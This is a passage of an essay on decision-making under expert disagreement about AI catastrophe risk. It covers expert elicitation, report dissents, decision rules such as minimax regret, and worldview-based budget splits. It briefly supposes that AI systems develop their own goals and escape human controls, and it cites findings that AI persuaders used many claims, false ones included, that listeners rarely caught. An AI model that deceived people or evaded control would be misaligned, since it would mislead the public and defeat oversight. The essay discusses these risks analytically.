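In a hypothetical case, four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it. The linear pool of 20% and 0.12% depends on the higher estimate for the same reason.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the industry's research institute then sponsored a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). In its 1997 guidelines, the committee attributed such differences largely to how the studies had used their experts. Regulators have since revised the procedure, most recently in *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018).

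The procedure separates arguing from judging. In the more demanding kinds of study, specialists review the data at a first workshop. At a second, proponents defend their models and answer questions from their rivals, while a separate team of evaluators runs the questioning. Evaluators may hold strong views, but they have to set them aside and assess every model on its merits. They draft a combined model, present it for criticism at a third workshop, and justify each choice in writing. Independent reviewers follow the whole process and can object while there is still time to make changes.

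The evaluators have to capture the "center, body, and range" of what informed specialists think, meaning the best estimate, the interpretations that deserve most of the weight, and the less likely ones that are still defensible. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats these specialists as a hypothetical community whose members all know the project's data. Evaluators therefore have to judge what well-informed specialists would think, rather than just counting opinions. Later guidelines call instead for the range of technically defensible interpretations. The model of someone in expert 5's position no longer gets a fifth of the weight automatically. It may get more, or almost none, depending on how well it holds up under questioning.

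The evaluators put their conclusions into a logic tree. Each fork is a disputed question, each branch is a possible answer with a weight, and the weights at a fork add up to 1. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the weight of that path. Suppose evaluators of AI risk give a 40% chance that advanced systems will develop goals of their own. If that happens, they give a 30% chance that people's controls over those systems will fail. They also estimate the risk of catastrophe at the end of each path:

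| Path | Weight | Risk on this path | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goals of their own | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Own goals, controls hold | 28% | 2% | 0.56% |
| Own goals, controls fail | 12% | 30% | 3.60% |
| All paths | 100% | | 4.22% |

The average is above the 2% threshold, so the organization adopts the safeguard. The tree also shows that this decision depends on the chance that controls fail. If the evaluators lowered the estimated chance from 30% to below about 10%, the average would fall below 2% and the organization would reject the safeguard. A sceptic who wants to stop the safeguard can therefore argue that the 30% estimate is too high.

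The weighted average is still a linear pool, and a path with 12% of the weight supplies 85% of the average. But someone has now examined that path and defended its weight in writing, which is an improvement. It is harder to say whether the procedure makes hazard estimates more accurate, because the earthquakes that matter most may come thousands of years apart.

A defensible range would also be harder to define for AI risk. Seismologists largely agree on how to test a model of shaking, and each new earthquake gives them recordings to test it with. The concerned and sceptical sides disagree about which arguments deserve any weight. Evaluators from machine learning and from safety research might well set different ranges, so an organization would need both on the team. If they couldn't agree on one tree, the organization should publish their trees separately.

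### Reports that leave the disagreement in

An organization can also ask its experts for a shared report in which dissenters can record their objections. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set rules for doing this in what became the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Authors must state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. If the advisory panel, whose members are mostly government nominees, can't reach consensus, the chair decides the text. Panel members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page still described this option in July 2025, while the second edition was being prepared.

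Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published that edition in February, with more than 100 contributors. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a more normal technology. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the introduction that contributors "differ on some points", and they include a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any other individual. Readers can see that the authors consulted both sides, but they can't tell which passages Hinton or Narayanan would reject.

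The report is most useful where it explains why experts disagree. Some economists expect AI to have little effect on total employment, and others expect large falls in jobs and wages. Bengio and colleagues trace part of this split to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. A legislature can watch for evidence on both. Bengio and colleagues also tell policymakers to prepare for loss of control, a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing they describe as uncertain. That describes the field fairly, but it doesn't give policymakers a probability to compare with a 2% threshold.

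The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) offers a broad consensus that no member has to endorse on every point. A critic objected in Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's mandate was to document disagreements as well as consensus. A general disclaimer protects the members, but a government can't learn from it which findings are in dispute.

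Named dissents are more informative, provided decision-makers see them. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, saying the evidence did not make a compelling case. Energy Department specialists thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for enriching uranium, although their department accepted the overall conclusion on other grounds. Air Force intelligence doubted Iraq's small drones were meant to deliver chemical or biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear programme.

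The classified estimate contained these objections, but few members of Congress read it before they voted to authorize war. The public version mentioned that some unidentified specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it left out the State Department's broader dissent. A legislature could avoid this by requiring every summary to include each dissent beside the conclusion it disputes. Wallop complained in 1978 that dissents in the Soviet estimates had for years been confined to "little footnotes". Placing dissents more prominently would not have corrected the estimate's claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, because no agency dissented from that claim.

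### Does the more persuasive side win?

Critics of debate object that it rewards persuasiveness instead of truth. People often cite the Munk Debate of June 2023 in Toronto, where Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. About 67% of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of 3 points against the motion, so the sceptical side won, although most of the audience still agreed with the motion.

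The vote is weak evidence. The voting system broke down on the night, and the organizers asked for votes by email afterwards, so the people who answered may not have been typical. Even if the two sides were equally persuasive, we should expect a small swing against the majority. If 9% of each camp had changed their minds, the larger camp would have lost about 6 points and gained about 3. The motion also didn't specify how likely a threat has to be, so two people who both put the risk at 3% could have voted on opposite sides.

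*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and researched them in advance. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the humans did.

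The number of checkable claims largely predicted who would persuade, accounting for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners rarely noticed false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

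This is a serious problem for any debate before an untrained audience, but each person in the experiment heard only one persuader, with no opponent to point out false claims. An opponent would help, though perhaps not enough, because the AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and it usually takes longer to refute a claim than to make one. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. A committee that votes on the day of the hearing would decide before the effect had time to fade.

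All these conversations were in writing, which defenders of debate often recommend because it gives the decider time to check what each side says, but that alone did not remove the AI's advantage. When the researchers held the AI to about 50 words a message and made it take as long to reply as a debater would, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A regulator could limit each side to a fixed number of claims, require a source for each, and give the other side time to answer before anyone rules. This removes the advantage of volume, but it doesn't make true claims more convincing than false ones.

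The regulator would also have to watch who supplies the tools. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build persuasive AI could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In a hearing on AI safety, those companies would be parties to the dispute, and their critics might be using the companies' own models to prepare their case.

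Trained evaluators should be harder to mislead. Mazur (1981) observes that experts in a heated controversy tend to state their positions in ways that are hard to refute. He expected the judges of a science court to sort out such claims more easily than laypeople. In the persuasion experiments, the AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 among those who knew less, so ordinary knowledge helps only a little. But none of the participants had weeks to check the claims, or the power to demand sources and question the persuader's critics.

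Evaluators who must publish their reasons also let others catch their mistakes. The Munk audience did not have to explain its votes, so nobody can tell which arguments moved it or whether they were sound. If evaluators estimated a 30% chance that controls would fail because of a test that a laboratory misreported, they would have to cite the test, and a critic who found the error could show that the decision to buy the safeguard depended on that error.

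## Choosing without an agreed probability

Evaluators can question both sides at length and publish their reasons, but they still have to write down a number, such as a 30% chance that controls fail. If nobody has good grounds for any particular number, combining several gives false precision. A pooled risk of 10.06% looks like a measurement, but the organization knows only that one group of informed people says 20% and another says 0.12%. The average would be the same if every expert had said 10.06%, so it doesn't show whether they disagree.

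An organization can instead work out how each available action would turn out if the concerned side is right and if the sceptical side is right, then look for an action that does acceptably in both cases. It doesn't have to decide who is right or how much weight each expert deserves. This is especially attractive in a worldview disagreement, because people who will never agree about the danger may still agree about what to do.

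### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have only three ways to justify a probability to a doubter, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as insurers do when they price car insurance. Insurers have to choose a reference class, meaning the past cases they treat as comparable. Their estimates might vary by about 20% with that choice, which is tolerable for them. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely we are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

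Forecasters can also calculate from a theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to large ones and estimate how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. No accepted theory connects technical progress and government policy to an AI catastrophe in this way.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which outsiders might trust if the forecaster had a good record. But mistakes about very small probabilities barely affect a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster F who always knows the true probability, and a forecaster G who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They calculate that F and G would still have to make about a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G on the logarithmic score, and about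 a trillion on the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to these forecasts only in public policy, and accept that companies may find them helpful. They object partly because they think it is illegitimate for a democratic state to restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

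Their argument is strong against relying on an exact figure but weaker as a reason to do without probabilities, because the legislature must still choose even if it refuses to estimate the risk. If it rejects the safeguard, it acts as though the risk were below 2%, or as though something else, such as liberty, outweighed the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a claim about probabilities. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, asks how large that increase would be and what range of estimates their preferred policies are supposed to suit.

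The same reply contains an unintended argument for writing numbers down. Its hypothetical sceptic puts the risk at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. Those three numbers are inconsistent, since a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today. Nobody could have noticed this mistake if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible and that a big cyberattack would be worrying.

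A reader commenting on the original essay suggested a fairer test, in which a policy that should help even when the risk is negligible should also help when the risk is high. The safeguard fails Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the test, because at zero risk it leaves the organization 1 unit worse off and achieves nothing. Doing nothing is harmless at zero risk, but if the concerned side is right, it leaves the organization 9 units worse off than the safeguard would.

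### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn wants experts to give more numbers, so that decision-makers can see how much of an estimate comes from ignorance. He starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence guarantees a star on one side and rules it out on two, so the probability of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. A single estimate of 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen, would not show that range. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and the 4/6 Plausibility, which is what is left of 1 after subtracting the evidence against the claim.

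For AI, an expert would divide 100% among certainty in catastrophe (C), certainty in no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), written as [C, N, I]. Belief in catastrophe is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the implied probability is C / (C + N). An expert who claims to know everything relevant could reach a probability of 25% with [0.25, 0.75, 0], and one who claims to know almost nothing could reach it with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Experts at 0.1% and 25% can even have the same Belief, as with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would agree about the strength of the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much anyone knows.

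To combine independent experts, Lohn multiplies their triplets. His pair at 15% and 20% give this table if both are certain of no catastrophe for the rest:

| | Expert B: catastrophe, 0.20 | Expert B: no catastrophe, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: catastrophe, 0.15 | 0.03 (agree) | 0.12 (conflict) |
| Expert A: no catastrophe, 0.85 | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 (agree) |

The total conflict is 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%, the same as ordinary probability theory. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the experts had meant the probability they did not assign to the outcome as ignorance, rather than as evidence against it, both rules would give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. An organization therefore has to ask its experts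 which they mean before it combines their estimates.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can go badly wrong when sources conflict strongly. In *Zadeh Example*, one doctor gives meningitis a 99% chance and a brain tumour 1%, while another gives concussion 99% and a brain tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales the remainder to 1, so it treats the tumour as certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

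A defender can reply that if one doctor has truly ruled out concussion and the other has truly ruled out meningitis, only the tumour is left. Real experts are rarely so sure. If the organization treats each doctor as 95% reliable and counts the other 5% as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives about 48% each to meningitis and concussion and about 1% to the tumour. This removes the absurd answer, but someone has to choose how much ignorance to allow for. Lohn acknowledges that the available rules can produce strange and varied results, and that experts may be no better at stating Belief than at stating probability.

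If the two sides assign probabilities of 20% and 0.12% and leave no weight for ignorance, Dempster's rule gives 0.03%. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.02% and a Plausibility of 20%. Both rules assume independent evidence, which the two sides don't have, but the wide range under Yager's rule describes the dispute fairly. That range includes the 2% threshold, so the organization still needs a way to choose.

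### Worst-case loss and regret

It would be a mistake here to use the simplest cautious approach, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. A catastrophe can happen whatever the organization does, so the worst possible loss is 100 units without the safeguard and 101 with it. An organization that followed this approach would never pay for a safeguard that might fail.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 for choosing without a single agreed probability. The decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities, calculates each action's expected loss under every probability in the set, and chooses the action whose highest expected loss is smallest. The rule fits a common preference that no single probability can explain. Many people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture,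 whether they are betting on red or black.

Minimax regret, a rule from the statistician Leonard Savage, compares each action with what the organization could have done instead:

regret = expected loss of the action − lowest expected loss of any available action

For each expert view, the organization calculates every action's regret, which is how much worse its outcome would be than that of the best available action if that view were correct. It then chooses the action whose largest regret across the views is smallest. A large loss that no available action could have prevented adds nothing to an action's regret.

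The two rules can lead to different decisions once the organization has a third option. Suppose it can set up a trigger scheme, in which it prepares the safeguard now and brings it into force only if an agreed warning sign appears. The scheme costs 0.2 units in total and removes 45% of the risk, compared with 1 unit and 50% for the safeguard.

| | Nothing | Safeguard | Trigger scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
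| Expected loss if the risk is 20% | 20 | 11 | 11.2 |
| Expected loss if the risk is 0.12% | 0.12 | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| **Worst-case expected loss** | 20 | **11** | 11.2 |
| Regret if the risk is 20% | 9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Regret if the risk is 0.12% | 0 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| **Greatest regret** | 9 | 0.94 | **0.2** |

Under the worst-case rule, the organization adopts the safeguard, because 11 is slightly less than 11.2. Every action does worst at a risk of 20%, so this rule depends only on the results at that risk, not on how much the trigger scheme would save if the sceptical side is right. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine economics with climate science, describes such worst-case decisions as often too conservative. Under minimax regret, the organization sets up the trigger scheme, which neither side considers the best option but each considers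 only slightly worse than its own favourite.

The case for the trigger scheme depends on how reliable the warnings are. If they fail half the time, the scheme removes only 22.5% of the risk. Its expected loss at a risk of 20% rises to 15.7 and its greatest regret to 4.7, so the safeguard is the better choice under both rules. The safeguard's greatest regret is lower than the scheme's once warnings fail more than about 8% of the time. Whether AI would give enough warning is therefore as important to this decision as the probability of catastrophe.

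Climate researchers have applied minimax regret on a much larger scale. For *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), they used the published literature to build 100 models with different structures, derived candidate policies from them and tested each policy in every model. They averaged over uncertain quantities within each model, then chose the policy whose largest regret in any model was smallest, rather than averaging across models. This led to a policy with faster emissions cuts. An organization could treat the two sides of the AI dispute similarly, letting each keep its own probabilities, although neither side has a model as detailed as these.

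### Robust decision making

Both rules need a list of views and a loss for each action under each view. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at the RAND Corporation, helps an organization build that list and improve its plans along the way. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, the available actions and the main uncertainties.
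2. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions that make the plan fail.
4. The decision-makers compare ways of fixing those weaknesses, and either choose a plan or go back to the first step with new ideas.

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, drew up a 25-year plan that relied on much more groundwater and recycled water and did not account for climate change. RAND began helping the agency revisit the plan in 2007. The analysts tested it in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's success in meeting its own targets. In 120 cases, the plan and any shortages together cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate, which the agency counted as a failure.

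The analysts found that costs were high when three conditions occurred together: rain and snow fell by at least 10%, the share that reached the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. The plan should do reasonably well unless all three occur. The agency could then debate that combination rather than climate change in general.

The agency also considered adaptive versions of the plan, in which it would compare projected supply with demand every five years and act if the gap exceeded a set threshold. Adding these reviews to the original plan cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and stored more water for dry years. That version failed in 25 cases. According to Lempert and colleagues, the analysis helped the agency win support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change.

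A legislature would hope for that kind of agreement on AI, though the evidence comes from the people who designed the method. The drop from 120 failures to 25 across 200 simulated cases equals a drop in the probability of failure only if the cases are equally likely. Robust decision making avoids relying on a single forecast, but the result still depends on which cases the analysts choose. If they had included more dry futures, the original plan would have looked worse.

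For AI, the method may be most useful for asking what someone would have to believe to prefer one action to another. Lempert and colleagues asked this when Congress debated renewing federal terrorism insurance in 2007. Official analysts had estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Under almost any other assumption about compensation, the programme saved money. People who disagreed about terrorism could see that the official conclusion depended on an unrealistic assumption about Congress.

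The same question about the safeguard has an exact answer:

| Share of the time that warnings work | Do nothing if the risk is | Use the trigger scheme if the risk is | Adopt the safeguard if the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 0.44% | 0.44% to 16% | above 16% |
| 90% | below 0.49% | 0.49% to 8.4% | above 8.4% |
| 50% | below 0.89% | 0.89% to 2.9% | above 2.9% |
| 20% | below 2% | never | above 2% |

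If warnings always work, an organization only has to believe that the risk is between 0.44% and 16% to choose the trigger scheme. The linear pool's 10.06% and the logarithmic pool's 1.70% are both in that range, so the choice of pooling rule no longer affects the decision, as it did when the safeguard was the only option. If warnings work only half the time, the pooling rule matters again, because the linear pool leads to the safeguard and the logarithmic pool to the trigger scheme.

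Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies similar thinking to AI companies and governments. He argues that plans based on contested forecasts tend to end in gridlock or overconfidence, but that people who disagree about probabilities can still tell each other what they would do if particular events occurred. He proposes a public registry where laboratories, cloud providers and government agencies would file such plans before a crisis. They could also post bonds that they would lose if their declared trigger occurred and they did nothing. The registry and bonds would make a trigger scheme more credible, but filing a plan doesn't ensure that anyone will notice when the trigger occurs.

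### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties use the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that policymakers may, or should, act against a serious threat before scientists are certain about it. No single version is generally accepted. Under a weak version, uncertainty is merely no excuse for inaction, and the sceptical side could accept that while still rejecting the safeguard as too expensive. A strong version forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe, so it contradicts itself if inaction might cause one too.

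Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure and make the risks worse in the long run. Anyone who accepts this has a precautionary argument against the restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their own main assumptions proved wrong, and they call this robustness. Yet they also advise governments to cautiously pursue some measures, such as promoting open models, that do not meet this definition because, as they admit, the measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

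In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right. They want a stronger justification when a rule restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. This is a reasonable standard for a legislature, but a legislature needs some estimate of the harm to judge whether the justification is strong enough.

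Philosophers also disagree about whether precaution allows a decision-maker to combine expert opinions. Martin Peterson argued in 2007 that the precautionary principle works better as a guide to what to believe than as a guide to what to do. He held that a precautionary assessment must consider every expert's view, not just those of the most prominent experts. A decision-maker must believe what all the experts believe, may believe what at least some of them believe, and must not believe what none of them believes. Peterson opposed merging their opinions into one probability because the result would probably look more precise than it was. For example, if one doctor gives a treatment a 30% chance of working and another gives it 90%, the average of 60% makes the treatment look likely to work and hides the disagreement.

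That is a good objection to averaging, but a decision-maker can combine the opinions without averaging them by keeping both 30% and 90% as a set. Peterson's own rule has a worse problem, because it allows a decision-maker to believe whatever at least one expert believes. A minister could adopt the most famous expert's opinion and disregard the rest, which the requirement to consider everyone should have prevented. Keeping the whole set prevents this. For AI, the set would include both 0.12% and 20%.

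However, the set doesn't determine the decision. If the organization acts only when an action is best under every view, it can never choose, because doing nothing is best at 0.12% and the safeguard is best at 20%. If it rules out only actions that every view ranks below the same alternative, all three options survive. To choose among them, it needs something like the worst-case rule or minimax regret, and both can give a single view a great deal of influence.

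### Does the most extreme scenario win?

The worst-case rule is particularly vulnerable to a single high estimate. In the safeguard example, only the highest estimate counts, so one expert who said 20% would lead the organization to adopt the safeguard even if a thousand others said 0.12%. Someone who wanted the safeguard adopted could ensure it by getting one sufficiently worried person onto the panel.

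Minimax regret is harder to manipulate in this way. It favours the trigger scheme until someone estimates the risk at more than about 35%, at which point the scheme's greatest regret exceeds the safeguard's 0.94. An estimate of 90% would raise the scheme's greatest regret to 3.7. Sceptics cannot counter this with a lower probability, because even an estimate of zero would raise the safeguard's greatest regret only to 1, but they can claim a higher cost. Suppose the trigger scheme is unavailable and sceptics describe a future in which the risk is 0.12% and the safeguard costs 10 units because it delays valuable medicines. The safeguard's greatest regret is then 9.94, compared with 9 for doing nothing, so the organization does nothing.

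Regret also depends on which actions are being considered. Suppose someone proposes a moratorium that costs 6 units and removes 90% of the risk. At a risk of 20%, its expected loss is 8, so the regret from every other action increases. The greatest regret is now 3 for the safeguard, 3.2 for the trigger scheme and 5.9 for the moratorium. An organization that minimizes its greatest regret would therefore switch from the trigger scheme to the safeguard, even though it doesn't choose the moratorium. Under the worst-case rule, it would adopt the moratorium.

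Supporters of these methods accept that the methods need limits. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* agrees that focusing on wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, and points to research on how to select relevant scenarios. Climate modellers can require a model to reproduce past data before they use it. The AI dispute has no comparable test, so an organization would have to limit the views it considers in some other way.

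An organization could reduce the influence of the extremes by taking a weighted average of each action's best and worst expected losses. In the safeguard example, every action's expected loss is highest at a probability of 20% and lowest at 0.12%, so this method is equivalent to a linear pool. Giving the worst case a weight of 50% is the same as giving the concerned side's estimate a weight of 50%, and the organization still has to justify that weight.

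The organization could also ignore estimates at the ends of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. If the organization used only those two figures, both rules would lead to the trigger scheme. But it would have excluded the 20% estimate for being unusual, without examining the reasons for it, and if the concerned side is right, the people it excluded understood the danger best.

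A better limit is to admit any view whose supporters can defend it under questioning, as the earthquake evaluators do with competing models. This still requires a judgement about plausibility, which critics can fairly call an implicit probability, but it is much less demanding than choosing between 10.06% and 1.70%. Under minimax regret, with the three original options and reliable warnings, the organization can admit an expert who says 25% without changing its decision. It has to examine the case for 90% much more carefully, because admitting that view would change its choice from the trigger scheme to the safeguard.

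## Giving each worldview a share of the decision

The trigger scheme worked as a compromise because neither side lost much. An organization can't count on finding such an option, but if it has a large budget or many decisions to make, it may not need one. A funder can let the concerned side direct some of its money and the sceptical side direct the rest. A laboratory can divide its computing power the same way, and a regulator can divide its inspectors' time.

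Giving each worldview a share is attractive when nobody can merge the two views. Neither side has to accept a pooled number that it doesn't believe. Each side spends its share on the projects its own reasoning supports, so the opportunities that each view considers best get money. If one side turns out to be badly wrong, the organization has wasted only that side's share, and it already has people working on the other side's projects.

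### One funder's buckets

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has worked this way for a decade. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky described the policy as putting significant resources behind every worldview the organization finds highly plausible. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. A worldview can mix beliefs about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty.

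His clearest example was farming. The organization estimated that campaigns against cages bought the equivalent of a year of life for a hen for about one cent. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its top charity prevented the loss of a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if the two years are valued equally, and none if hens have no moral weight. A funder that simply maximized expected value might spend all its money on hens even if it saw only a 1% chance that they matter.

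Karnofsky's main reason for not putting all the money behind the best-looking worldview was diminishing returns. In causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, he guessed that ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose a funder has ten equal shares of money to divide among ten worldviews, and one share does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving each worldview one share does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving all ten shares to the best does only 2 × 5 = 10. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument fails if one worldview looks orders of magnitude better than the rest.

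Karnofsky also appealed to fairness. People with different values, negotiating before they know which of them will be rich, might well agree that whoever gets the money should support everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. By the same guess about returns, the rich person would then achieve about half as much for their own cause as they could have, but the others would gain far more. Working in several fields also means the funder has staff and knowledge ready if its views change. He did not recommend the approach to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

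*Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) proposed dividing Open Philanthropy's capital into "buckets" and judging the grants from each by the standards of a different worldview. Karnofsky thought an equal split "blunt and unprincipled" but useful as a starting point. Open Philanthropy planned to adjust the shares based on how plausible each worldview seemed, how much was at stake if it was right, and possible deals between worldviews. It expected to give at least half of the money to improving the long-term future, including work on AI risk, and about 10% to straightforward charity.

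Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews, built around global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. The organization generally allocates money by how credible it finds each one overall, though it claims no precise formula. It accepts that this will not maximize impact by any single standard. Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) puts the organization's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces a further pledge, under which a health charity will gain if those investments do well.

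### Dividing a budget between the two sides

Suppose a funder can spend its budget on AI safety or on health. A unit spent on health does 1 unit of good on both views. A unit spent on safety does 10 on the concerned view and 0.06 on the sceptical view, which is what the safeguard saves at risks of 20% and 0.12%. For simplicity, returns don't diminish. If *s* is the share of the budget that goes to safety, the two sides value the result at

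concerned: 10*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + 9*s*

sceptical: 0.06*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 − 0.94*s*

If the funder averages the two values with equal weights, safety is worth 5.03 per unit and health is worth 1, so the whole budget goes to safety. The same happens whenever the concerned side has more than about 9.5% of the weight. Diminishing returns would shift some money to health, but if ten times the money always did twice the good, safety would still get 91% of the budget at equal weights. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to spread money around, but they don't by themselves justify giving each side its own bucket.

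Equal buckets send 50% to safety. Another way to find a fair division is to ask what the two sides would agree to if they bargained. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950, which is to choose the option that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If a failed negotiation means that the funder spends nothing, both sides start from zero and the product is

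(1 + 9*s*) × (1 − 0.94*s*)

This is largest when *s* is about 48%.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list four conditions that only Nash's solution meets together. It leaves no available option that is better for one side and no worse for the other. It treats identical bargainers identically. Its choice stays the same if someone removes an option that the bargainers would not have chosen, whereas regret can change when such an option is added or removed. Its choice also stays the same if either side rescales its values. If the concerned side multiplied all its values by 1,000, the product would be 1,000 times as large at every *s* and would still peak at 48%. The result of averaging, by contrast, depends on the scale. If the funder counted each of the sceptical side's units as ten, the average would send the whole budget to health.

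When the sides deserve different weights, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) raises each side's gain to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results. The next table shows safety's share of the budget.

| Concerned side's weight | Averaging | Buckets in proportion to weight | Weighted Nash bargaining from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
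| 10% | 100% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 100% | 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 48% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% | 77% |

Critics can fairly object that the weights are arbitrary, but a mistaken weight does less damage with proportional buckets than with averaging. If the funder raises the concerned side's weight from 9% to 10%, averaging moves the entire budget, while proportional buckets move only 1% of it. Equal buckets are easier to exploit, since a side could raise its share from a half to two-thirds by presenting itself as two worldviews. This wouldn't work with weighted bargaining, because the two halves would have to share the side's original weight.

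The starting point is also open to dispute. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider starting each side from its worst available result, which in this example gives 50% instead of 48%. Kaczmarek and colleagues start from proportional buckets, so the sides depart from them only if both gain. The choice matters little here, but it can matter a lot when one side is happy with the status quo. For example, if a model will go on sale unless the two sides agree otherwise, the sceptical side loses nothing by refusing every deal.

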